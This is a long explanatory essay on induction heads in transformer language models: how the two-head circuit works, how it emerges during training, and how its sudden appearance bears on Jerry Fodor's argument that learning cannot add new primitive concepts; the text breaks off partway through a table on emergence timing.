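# Induction heads and whether neural networks gain new representational capacities

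## How an induction head works and why its sudden appearance raises a question

An induction head is a small component that forms during training inside transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. If the current word has occurred earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of the word that followed it there. After reading "Mr Dursley", for example, a model becomes more likely to predict "Dursley" when "Mr" appears again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a mechanism that regular attention heads acquire during standard training, and engineers do not build it in.

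A network trains for a while without any induction heads, and then, within a short stretch of training, several form and the network becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This sudden change bears on an old philosophical dispute over whether learning can let a mind represent something it could not represent before. Jerry Fodor argued that, for basic concepts, it cannot. Induction heads make a good test case because in small models researchers can trace the whole mechanism down to the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes.

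### Tokens, the residual stream and one attention head

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. " Ralph" with a space in front might be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". At every position, the model outputs an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next.

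Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a code for the token at that position and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. The induction circuit depends on different parts of the vector encoding different information, such as the token at that position and something about a neighbouring token. This is possible because the vector is long and layers seldom erase what is already there.

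Much of a transformer's arithmetic treats each position separately. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three matrices of weights: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the query from $i$ and the key from every position $j$ up to and including $i$ (later positions are off limits, since the model is supposed to predict them). It multiplies query and key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

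$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

One more matrix maps this output back into the residual stream at position $i$. Researchers say that position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large, but the term doesn't imply awareness.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys, which determine where it reads from, are separate from its values, which determine what information it moves. The key at a position can therefore encode one fact about that position while the value encodes another.

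### The induction circuit on four tokens

Suppose a model has just read the sequence A B C A, where A, B and C are any three different tokens. If the text is going to repeat itself, the next token is B. The induction circuit predicts B using two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier of the two is the previous-token head. Its queries and keys depend only on position, so every position attends to the one immediately before it. The head copies that neighbour's identity into a part of the residual stream that the position's own token code does not use. Afterwards, position 2 holds the code for B and a code meaning "preceded by A". Position 3 holds C and "preceded by B", and position 4 holds A and "preceded by C".

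The second head, the induction head itself, sits in a later layer. Its query weights read a position's own token, while its key weights read the "preceded by" part. At the second A, the query encodes A, and the only key that also encodes A is at position 2, where B stands, so the head attends there. Its value weights read the token's own identity, so the head copies B to position 4, which raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the shift of the key by one token the central trick. Without it, a search for matching tokens would lead the head to the first A instead of the B that follows.

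Suppose the codes for A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The keys at the four positions are then (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first key is zero because nothing precedes the first A. If the query at the second A is 6 times the code for A, or (6, 0, 0), the four scores are 0, 6, 0 and 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, position 2 receives 403/406, or about 99%, of the attention.

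The multiplier 6 is a property of the weights, and training sets it. With a multiplier of 1, the matching position gets 2.72/5.72, or about 48%, of the attention. With 0, every position gets 25% and the head averages the text so far. We can measure how much this matters for prediction with a toy model. Its vocabulary has only these three tokens, and it multiplies the head's output by 5 before a final softmax turns it into probabilities. The last column below gives the loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

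| Score at the matching position | Attention on B | Probability of B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 18% | 1.70 |
| 1 | 48% | 57% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 87% | 97% | 0.035 |
| 6 | 99% | 99% | 0.014 |

In the top row, the toy model does worse than a random guess among three tokens, because A occurs twice in the text and an average that weights every token equally copies mostly A. Nearly all of the improvement comes as the score rises from 0 to about 3.

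When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special marker at the start of the text and contributed nothing. When it has appeared several times, the attention splits among the tokens that followed it. In A B A C A B A, with scores of 6 at each match, B gets about 66% of the attention and C about 33%, which is close to the proportions in which they followed A. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses this behaviour mathematically and finds that, when its attention is soft, the circuit can also reproduce smoothing, an older language modelling technique that reserves some probability for continuations that have not yet appeared in the text.

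In trained models, the first head matches the diagram very closely, but the induction head matches it less well. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). His group took a two-layer model, replaced each head's learned attention with an idealised version, and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this repaired. For the first head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to matches on two tokens in a row recovered a further 10%. So roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution falls outside the textbook description, and some of that may come from the fuzzy matching of words with similar meanings that Scherlis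 also mentions.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second mechanism for induction in GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. The first head attends to an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the second head moves that position forward by one and reads the token there. The input and output are the same as in the standard circuit, but the first head passes on a position in the text instead of the identity of a neighbouring token.

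### Why the rule covers any pair of tokens

A cheaper way to predict B after A would be to store the pair. The simplest language models do just that: they record during training that "grass" often follows "green" and reproduce it. Nautilus' *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates the limits of this with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A transformer with a single layer of attention can finish the sentence, because training has tied "Doctor" to common surnames and "Smith" to itself, so a head can pick "Smith" out of the context and copy it. Change the name to the invented "Gigamuru" and the prediction fails, since no stored association covers it. The two-layer circuit has no such trouble. The previous-token head marks "Gigamuru" as preceded by "Doctor" exactly as it would mark any other word, and the induction head copies whatever carries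 the mark. (A real tokenizer would probably break "Gigamuru" into familiar pieces, and the circuit would copy them one after another.)

One problem with tables is their size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and Elhage and colleagues note that the expanded table for a single head has about that many entries. Even a complete table would not help, because training fixes its entries for every text, while "Doctor" goes with "Gigamuru" in this text and may not in the next. Instead of storing such pairs, the induction circuit's weights have to store a match between the code for "A" and the code for "preceded by A" for each token, plus a way of copying. That requires on the order of 50,000 matches, and one matrix that treats all tokens alike can supply them together.

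In the hardest test, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a string of random tokens, repeated three times. Its training data contained nothing similar, and knowing which words usually go together could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues state the rule generally, writing that it holds "regardless of what A and B are".

They add in a footnote that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B, and there is direct evidence that the generality depends on the training data. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences of characters. In each sequence a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, which the experimenters chose afresh for every sequence, so the model could learn the successor only from the context. When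 the triggers were the same few characters throughout training, the resulting induction head was active for only those characters. When the experimenters drew new triggers for each sequence, the head was active for every repeated character. Accuracy was over 99% in the first case and 95% in the second. The architecture could support the general rule in both cases, but the model learned it only from the varied data. Bietti and colleagues take the narrow head as a sign of a "memory" in the attention layer, meaning that the head matches characters using a kind of stored list, with one entry for each character that was useful to match during training.

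*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the part of the residual stream that holds the previous token to a variable in a computer program, a slot whose contents change from text to text while the operations on it stay the same. The comparison fits well for a head that works for any token. A head that works for only two characters out of 65 is better compared to a short list, although it behaves the same way as the general head on those two characters.

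### Weights, loss and two senses of learning

Before training a network's weights are random, and its predictions are worthless. If it gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 50,000, about 10.8 nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and certainty in the right answer brings the loss to 0. Training lowers the average by gradient descent. A program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then works out, for each weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

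$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats many thousands of times, adjusting the weights only to improve prediction of the next token. No part of it specifically targets induction or copying.

Bietti and colleagues worked out what these steps do in a simple case, where one matrix maps the current token directly to a prediction of the next. The matrix's gradient is a sum over pairs of tokens, and each pair contributes in proportion to the difference between the probability the model gives it and the frequency with which it occurs. If "Obama" follows "Barack" more often than the model predicts, the next step strengthens that link, and the link stops growing once prediction and frequency agree. After many steps the matrix is a weighted sum of such links, in effect a stored table of associations. An induction circuit builds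 up less directly because it has two parts in series. In the four-token example, the score at B depends both on what the previous-token head has written there and on how strongly the induction head's weights respond to it, so the score is zero if either is zero.

A loss curve plots average loss against the amount of training. It typically drops fast at first, as the model learns easy regularities like common word pairs, and then flattens. In transformers with at least two layers, the curve briefly steepens again early in training, and induction heads form during this period. Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

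In-context learning, which improves during the phase change, means better prediction from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A trained model uses the same weights on the first page of a novel as on the last, but it predicts the last page better because it has more context. People often use the term more narrowly for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task such as translation from a handful of examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues use the broader sense, and they measure it by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. If those losses are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the model has 0.4 nats of in-context learning. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. They also concede a more serious drawback, which is that a single score doesn't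 show what kind of use the model makes of its context.

Some researchers call the same phenomenon metalearning. Olsson and colleagues avoid the word because it implies that a model reading a prompt learns to do something new, when it might only be "locating" an ability it already had. They were writing about single prompts, but the same doubt applies to training.

### Discovery and the standard test

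Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in December 2021, after reverse-engineering attention-only transformers with at most two layers. In the two-layer model, they found second-layer heads whose keys drew on a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token, and they worked out from the weights what the combination computed. The name comes from inductive reasoning, here the inference that if B followed A earlier, it is likely to follow A again.

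The follow-up appeared in March 2022, after Chris Olah, one of the researchers, had noticed an odd bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters (weights), using checkpoints, or copies of a model saved along the way. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads early in training, in the same window in which in-context learning rose. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam and not part of the team, applied the same criterion to the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

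Identifying the mechanism from the weights is practical only in very small models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's probability. The prefix-matching score measures the first condition. To compute it, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest, repeat the string four times and put a start marker in front. They use random tokens because on ordinary prose a head could land in the right place just by attending to words that would plausibly come next. They then average the head's attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats, and do the same for ten such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score a few hundredths at most. Three heads they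 selected from their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

Because the score needs only a head's attention pattern, it can be computed for models of any size and at every training checkpoint. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the 2% of heads that score highest through the training of models with 3 billion parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use induction heads as the case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what computations a trained network performs). The score measures only where a head attends, so copying has to be tested separately. Heads also fall along a continuum, and the point at which one counts as an induction head is a convention, so a claim that the circuit "appeared" at a certain moment is a claim about how steeply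 the score rose.

### A new capacity or a new use

The sudden appearance of induction heads raises the question of whether the network has gained a capacity that it lacked or found a new use for one that it had. The network's behaviour suggests a gain. Before the phase change, none of its heads attends reliably to the token that followed the last A, and the network cannot continue a random string that it has already read once. Afterwards it can, even when the string combines tokens in ways that it never met in training. But the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the form of the attention equation were all fixed before training began, and at least one possible setting of the weights already computed induction. Gradient descent moved the network from one setting to another. The answer therefore depends largely on whether a capacity belongs to the architecture, which could have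 computed the rule from the start, or to the network with its current weights, which at first could not. Choosing a definition would settle that but explain very little. The harder question is whether training resembles what Fodor thought all learning had to be, a selection among contents that the learner can already represent, or whether the network comes to represent something, such as "the token before this one was A", that nothing in it represented when training began.

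## Fodor's argument that learning cannot add new primitive concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this argument repeatedly over more than thirty years, changing its premises along the way. It first appeared in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which proposed that thinking takes place in a system of internal symbols that works much like a language, with concepts as its words. Someone who has the concept CHOCOLATE (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) can think about chocolate, want some and plan how to get it. Some concepts are complex, such as PURPLE ACCORDION, which has PURPLE and ACCORDION as parts. Others are primitive, which means that the thinker has not built them out of other concepts. Fodor asked whether anyone could learn a primitive concept.

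### Working out what a "dax" is

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) reconstructs Fodor's reasoning with an invented word, "dax". An experimenter shows a learner objects of various sizes, shapes and colours and says whether each one is a dax. The experimenter's secret rule is that a dax is anything SMALL OR RED, and after enough examples the learner works it out.

Fodor knew of only one kind of process that could take a learner from the examples to the right answer for good reasons. The learner forms hypotheses about what "dax" means and checks them against the examples. To form these hypotheses, she must already have some concepts, such as SMALL, RED, CIRCLE and BLUE, and ways of combining them, such as AND, OR and NOT.

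Psychologists often model this kind of learning with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by how well $h$ predicted the latest example $d$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose the learner considers four hypotheses, with made-up starting probabilities that favour the simpler ones. She then hears that a small blue circle and a large red square are both daxes.

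| Hypothesis | At the start | After the small blue circle | After the large red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| RED | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| SMALL AND RED | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| SMALL OR RED | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| HEAVY (a concept she lacks) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learner ends up certain of a hypothesis she had thought unlikely, but it was on her list from the beginning. If "dax" had meant HEAVY, and she neither had that concept nor could build it from the others, no number of examples would have helped, because a prior probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. Fodor called the process in the table belief fixation. The learner finds out which of her concepts goes with the word, and Fodor denied that this amounts to gaining a concept.

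The 1975 argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can test only those hypotheses that she can already express.
3. If the concept is complex, like SMALL OR RED, she expresses the hypothesis with concepts she already has, so her system of representation could express that content all along.
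4. If the concept is primitive, no combination of her other concepts is equivalent to it. The only hypothesis that states it correctly uses the concept itself, so she must have it beforehand.
5. Learning therefore changes which hypotheses she believes and never adds to what she can express.

Fodor's conclusion concerns expressive power, the range of contents that a system of representation can express. Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, states it as the claim that nobody can learn a language whose predicates pick out sets of things that her existing system could not. Rule and Piantadosi compare the mind to the programming language Python. People write new and useful Python programs every day, but none of them enables Python to express something it couldn't before.

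Fodor pressed the same point against the psychologist Jean Piaget in a debate published in 1980. Piaget held that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the last. Fodor answered that nobody had any idea how learning could take a mind from a poorer conceptual system to a richer one. *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) interprets both early texts as allowing that hypothesis testing can produce complex concepts and denying only that it can produce simple ones.

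Fodor did not claim much originality for this argument. In the symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he said that empiricist philosophers since John Locke had taken the point about primitive concepts for granted, and that David Hume thought it obvious that such concepts were innate. The outrage over his argument came from the further premise that most concepts are primitive.

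### How the 1981 and 2008 versions differ

An empiricist can accept all five steps if there are few primitive concepts. Perhaps only sensory concepts like RED are primitive, and people build XYLOPHONE, GRANDMOTHER and the rest out of them. In 1981 Fodor argued that this doesn't work, because almost no ordinary concept has a definition. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, discuss his example, the verb "paint". It can't mean to cover something with paint, since an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't help, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her own shoes has not painted them. Requiring an intention to cover the surface wrongly includes Michelangelo, who covered the Sistine ceiling on purpose but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Fodor then tried requiring that covering the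 surface be the painter's primary intention. But when Michelangelo dips his brush, his primary intention towards its tip is to cover it with paint, and he still isn't painting the tip.

Fodor also rejected the idea that concepts are built from typical features. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish, which nobody could work out from the typical pet and the typical fish.

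If ordinary concepts have no internal structure, they are primitive, and the 1975 argument implies that nobody learns them. This is radical concept nativism, the view that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate. Laurence and Margolis put an adult's vocabulary at 60,000 words or more, which gives a minimum for the number of innate concepts. The total would also have to include concepts for words that people have yet to coin. Fodor's list notoriously included CARBURETOR, and he ended the 1981 paper by admitting, "I am not convinced myself." The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepted the logic "unconditionally" but rejected the conclusion, because he thinks that word meanings have internal structure. This version of the argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that they do not.

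In the 1981 paper, Fodor also made a concession about complex concepts, which his 1975 book had left unclear. He suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and become available to reasoning, memory and perception once the evidence confirms it. In that sense a person could learn SMALL OR RED, although her system could already express it.

By 2008 he had withdrawn the concession and dropped the claim about definitions, which he now thought unnecessary. The new version, which he had presented at the 2005 symposium, assumes only that any creature able to think of something as C already has the concept C. Testing whether daxes are the small or red things requires thinking of things as small or red, so the learner has SMALL OR RED before she starts. By the same reasoning, nobody learns BACHELOR, even if it means exactly UNMARRIED MAN, so it no longer matters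 which concepts are primitive. Fodor concluded that the idea of concept learning is confused.

The argument depends on a strong assumption about what having a concept is. Fodor opposed what he called pragmatism, the view that having a concept is being able to do something, typically to sort the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. He thought that people sort by thinking, so the ability to sort is a sign that someone has the concept, not what having it is. The philosopher Andy Clark objected from the audience that the argument works only if one accepts that there is no essential connection between grasping a concept and being able to act. Fodor replied that concepts combine, as BROWN and COW do to give BROWN COW, but two sorting skills do not combine to give a third.

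This disagreement affects how to interpret the evidence about induction heads, because the standard test for them, the prefix-matching score, is a kind of sorting test. A pragmatist could conclude from a high score that the network has some grasp of "the token that followed the last A", while Fodor would conclude only that the network does something useful.

### Learning a concept and merely acquiring it

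Fodor did not hold that everyone is born with every concept already active. He told the symposium that "innate" and "learned" are not the only two options, since a concept might arrive during life without being learned. He and his commentators mention a blow to the head, drugs, high doses of vitamins and futuristic brain surgery. More realistic cases include imprinting in animals and the growth of a child's memory, which might make longer thoughts possible. An experience can also trigger a concept, switching on one that the organism's biology had made available. In *Fodor's nativism*, Sterelny calls triggering a brute-causal, non-cognitive process.

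Fodor held that learning requires experience that is evidence for what the learner acquires. He imagined people who study hydrodynamics until they understand it very well, at which point the concept DOG pops into their heads. They have acquired the concept but haven't learned it, because hydrodynamics has no bearing on dogs. In 2008 he used this distinction between acquiring and learning a concept to propose how concepts might arise. A person first learns a stereotype of doorknobs, for example, by ordinary induction. Then the brain moves from the stereotype to the concept by a process with no rational steps, "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". Experience therefore helps people acquire concepts, but not by learning them.

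At the symposium, Stephen Laurence pressed Fodor on intermediate cases of concept acquisition. Suppose someone tracks the visible features of dogs, assumes that dogs share some hidden nature, and so acquires a concept that picks out dogs. Laurence counted this as learning because the person responds to her surroundings in a reasonable way. Fodor insisted that the relation had to be one of evidence, but he conceded that he had "no idea how to cash that out". Laurence gave up the word "learning" but kept his main claim that such concepts are neither innate nor acquired in anything like the way a kick in the head might produce them. Sterelny likewise writes that the experience that leads to a new concept is not arbitrary.

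Gradient descent is also neither triggering nor hypothesis testing. A trigger in Fodor's sense could produce a concept unrelated to the experience, as if someone acquired SATURN on first seeing a swan. What a network learns, however, depends on its training text in an intelligible way. Bietti and colleagues, for instance, got a narrow induction head or a general one depending on how varied the training data were. But nothing in the training procedure formulates a hypothesis about repeated text and looks for evidence on it.

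Whether a neural network could be a counterexample to Fodor's argument depends largely on how learning is defined. If learning means testing hypotheses, then a network that came to represent something new during training would have acquired the representation without learning it, and Fodor's argument would stand. But the argument would be much less interesting, because it would not apply to one of the main ways in which systems improve from data. If learning means any change that reliably fits a system to its evidence, the same network would be a counterexample. The second definition seems closer to what people ordinarily mean, but Fodor's argument uses the first.

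### The fixed space of weights

Rule and Piantadosi explain Fodor's argument and extend it to neural networks. A network's structure defines a set of possible weight settings, and each setting amounts to a different hypothesis about how to get from data to judgments. Training finds a setting that predicts well, but every possible setting was available from the start.

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a transformer and $f_\theta$ for the function from text to predictions that those weights produce. If there are $n$ weights, the architecture fixes a set of functions,

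$$F = \{ f_\theta : \theta \in \mathbb{R}^n \}$$

and training produces a series of settings $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$, each of which gives a member of $F$. In the toy induction circuit, where the score at the matching position could be anything from 0 to 6, an improvement from one end to the other would be a move between two members of the same set. The set is the same before the first step and after the last.

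The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it is not clear that it reveals anything specific to learning. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky explained the problem at the 2005 symposium. If X is the set of states that a changing system could end up in, and X is called a hypothesis space, then whatever state the system reaches was already in X, so it has found nothing new. Smolensky called this a tautology and suggested that the empirical scientists disagreed with Fodor because they took him to mean something more substantial. The same reasoning would apply to a lump of clay, since whatever shape a potter gives it was one of the shapes it could take. Alan Turing had raised a related puzzle in 1950, when he observed that the idea of a learning machine may seem paradoxical if the machine's rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it.

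Fodor interrupted to call Smolensky's version wrong, trivialising and insulting. He said the reason to speak of hypotheses is that the states between data and conclusion have logical form, meaning they are made of parts that determine what counts as evidence. The hypothesis "A dax is something small or red" has SMALL, OR and RED as parts, and a small blue circle supports it because of how those parts are combined. He added that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, ignore logical form.

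This reply is evidence against reading the weight-space version as Fodor's own view. A setting of several billion weights is a hypothesis only in Smolensky's thin sense, unless someone can show that it has parts that work like the concepts SMALL, OR and RED. Fodor disowned the argument that a transformer "already had" induction because the right weights were possible, so his authority does not support it.

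A more careful Fodorian could argue that the network has such parts, since it has a code for each token and attention can combine information from two positions. "The token before this one was A" may then be a complex content that the network builds from them, as the learner builds SMALL OR RED. The comparison is strained in one respect, because the learner has a working OR before she meets her first dax. A transformer with random weights has the equation for attention, but no head in it yet moves the identity of the previous token to a place where another head can use it.

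At the symposium, Fodor discussed a closely related issue with James McClelland, one of the founders of connectionism. Fodor's view suggests that a network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output, must already encode the right concepts before the network can learn to connect those concepts to anything. McClelland called this priority an illusion. A few hidden units with random connections provide a rough starting point, and training can shape the internal code and its use together. An induction circuit needs something like this joint training, because neither of its two heads does its part of the job without the other. Fodor allowed that McClelland might be right about mappings from input to output, but said that nothing in the theory showed that the system could think about the contents of its hidden layers.

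### Four ways for a capacity to be new

An experiment that Sourabh Niyogi of MIT described at the same meeting illustrates the remaining ambiguity. People moved blocks around on a screen and saw some of them light up others. There were four kinds of block that looked the same, and three causal laws, each with an invented verb ("gorp", "pilk" or "seb"). Some people never discovered the kinds. They concluded that blocks activate one another more or less at random, and did no better than chance at choosing between the verbs. Others worked out the kinds and could tell the verbs apart.

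Niyogi argued that whether the first group lacked the three concepts depends on how concepts are counted. A developmental psychologist would count only the concepts that a person's present theory of the blocks makes available, which gives one, while a nativist would count those available from every theory that person could reach, which gives all three. He thought this dissolved the puzzle. Fodor disagreed, arguing that theories are made of concepts and so can't be their source.

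The same ambiguity applies to networks, where a capacity can be new to the architecture or new to the network with its current weights. It is new to the architecture only if no setting of the weights gave it before and some setting does now. Fodor denied that learning could add such a capacity, and for an ordinary transformer he is right, since training changes only the weights. An engineer could do so by adding a layer, but in Fodor's terms that is closer to surgery than to learning. The relevant evidence is mathematical proof about what the weights can compute, which no training run could overturn. Rule and Piantadosi's reply to Fodor starts from this sense of "new", claiming that human minds can already run any possible computation and so have no expressive power left to gain.

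Fodor has no reason to deny that a network can come to compute a function it didn't compute before, since people pick up new skills all the time. Researchers can test for this by giving checkpoints from before and after the phase change the same repeated random strings and comparing the predictions. If performance jumps, the network might have built the whole mechanism in that period, or half of it might already have been there, unused.

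It is harder to establish that the network represents something that nothing in it represented before. Fodor thought learning could not produce this gain, though he allowed that a mind might acquire it in some other way. For the induction circuit, the obvious candidate is the code meaning "preceded by A". Researchers could test whether the previous token can be decoded from the residual stream at each checkpoint, but a sensitive enough decoder could recover some of this information even from a network with random weights. If a head attended equally to every position up to its own, its output at C would be the same average for the sequences A B C and B A C, so it would carry no information about which token came just before C. Random weights make attention slightly uneven, so the two averages differ slightly and the decoder could tell them apart. Few people would say that such a network represents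 the previous token. A reasonable test would also check whether any later component responds to the difference, and whether the prediction changes when an experimenter alters it.

Finally, a representation might already exist and become usable by other parts of the system. Fodor accepted this in 1981, when he allowed confirmed hypotheses to become available to general thought. The philosopher Georges Rey later made a similar distinction in a dispute with the psychologist Susan Carey about how children learn numbers. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Rey granted that learning can increase "functioning psychological expressive power" but denied that it can increase "semantic expressive power". Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues against Rey that learning can create primitives that no earlier concepts define.

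For induction heads, the relevant evidence comes from timing and interventions. If the previous-token code is in place long before any later head reads it, the phase change looks like a new use of an existing representation, which Fodor accepted. If the code and the head that reads it develop together, from traces too faint to affect anything, the phase change looks more like the gain in representational capacity that he denied. Even then, he could answer that the network acquired the code without learning it. Measurements of the network could not refute that answer unless he first said when data count as evidence for the result.

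## What is observed when language models are trained

Researchers can find when a model gains a capacity by saving checkpoints throughout training and giving each one the same test. Most later work on the arrival of induction heads starts from the 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues tracked this way. The small models had one to six layers. Each trained for 10,000 weight updates on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 50 updates. The six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, trained for much longer but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, one for each doubling of the number of updates.

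### The phase change

Early in training, the models made little use of long contexts. Their in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed until training ended. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change. The change came a little earlier in the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and took up perhaps 1 or 2% of training in the large ones.

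Heads with high prefix-matching scores first appeared in the same window as the bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that a visible bump is remarkable because the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, and the effect of learning an ability like arithmetic would be far too small to see in that average. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and no comparable rise in in-context learning.

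The researchers also recorded the loss of every checkpoint on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then reduced each checkpoint's losses to a point in two dimensions, so that each training run formed a path. The paths of all the models with two or more layers turned sharply during the phase change, while the path of the one-layer model did not.

To find out what the models were doing differently, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions from before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The predictions differed mostly on tokens that the passage repeats. The name "Dursleys" occurs several times, and the loss on its last token, "leys", dropped steeply during the phase change. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose. The passage mentions Mrs Dursley twice before it mentions Mrs Potter, so a model that copies whatever followed "Mrs" last time will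 wrongly predict "Dursley".

The mistake at "Mrs Potter" is better evidence of a copying rule than the improvement on the repeated name. A copying rule in particular would produce that mistake, whereas almost any new way of using context would help with a repeated name. Olsson and colleagues call the passage a single anecdote and offer it as an illustration.

The change is "sudden" only relative to the whole training run. The small models processed about a million tokens per update, so a change that lasted 2 billion tokens took about 2,000 small updates and spanned some 40 checkpoints. There is no evidence in the data that a single update created the circuit.

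### Shared text and sparse checkpoints

Models of very different sizes all changed at about the same time. But all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could have prompted the change in all of them at once. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this worry by training another set of small models on books alone, and these went through the same phase change. They ran each model only once, however, so they could not measure how much the timing varies between runs. Barez and colleagues report later work that compared runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set such things as a network's starting weights. In that work, capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially.

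Scheduled changes in the training settings are another possible cause. Olsson and colleagues lowered weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the phase change in the small models. But they also gradually increased the size of the training steps over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change in those models. They mention the overlap and do not think it matters, but the experiment cannot rule out that the increase affected the timing.

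For the large models, the main problem is that the checkpoints are too far apart. Most of these models were saved each time the number of training tokens doubled, including at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so they have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Two quantities that both changed between consecutive checkpoints could have changed a billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues concede that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in time.

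### A formula for when the heads appear

A better test of the timing is to change the training settings deliberately. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences a model processes before each update, and the context size, which is the length of each sequence in tokens. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 and context sizes from 4 to 2,048. They also included some larger models of their own and the public Pythia models, which have up to 7 billion parameters. They plotted each model's best prefix-matching score against training time, fitted a series of straight lines to the curve, and used the first bend in the fitted line to mark when induction heads emerged.

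The bend came at a predictable point. If $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size, the number of training tokens at emergence is

$$N = T \, B^{0.63} \, C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

An update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so dividing by that product gives the number of updates, $T / (B^{0.37} C^{0.62})$. For a context size of 1,024 the formula gives these values:

| Batch size | Tokens per update | Tokens at emergence | Updates at emergence |
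|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | 46 million | 2,800 |
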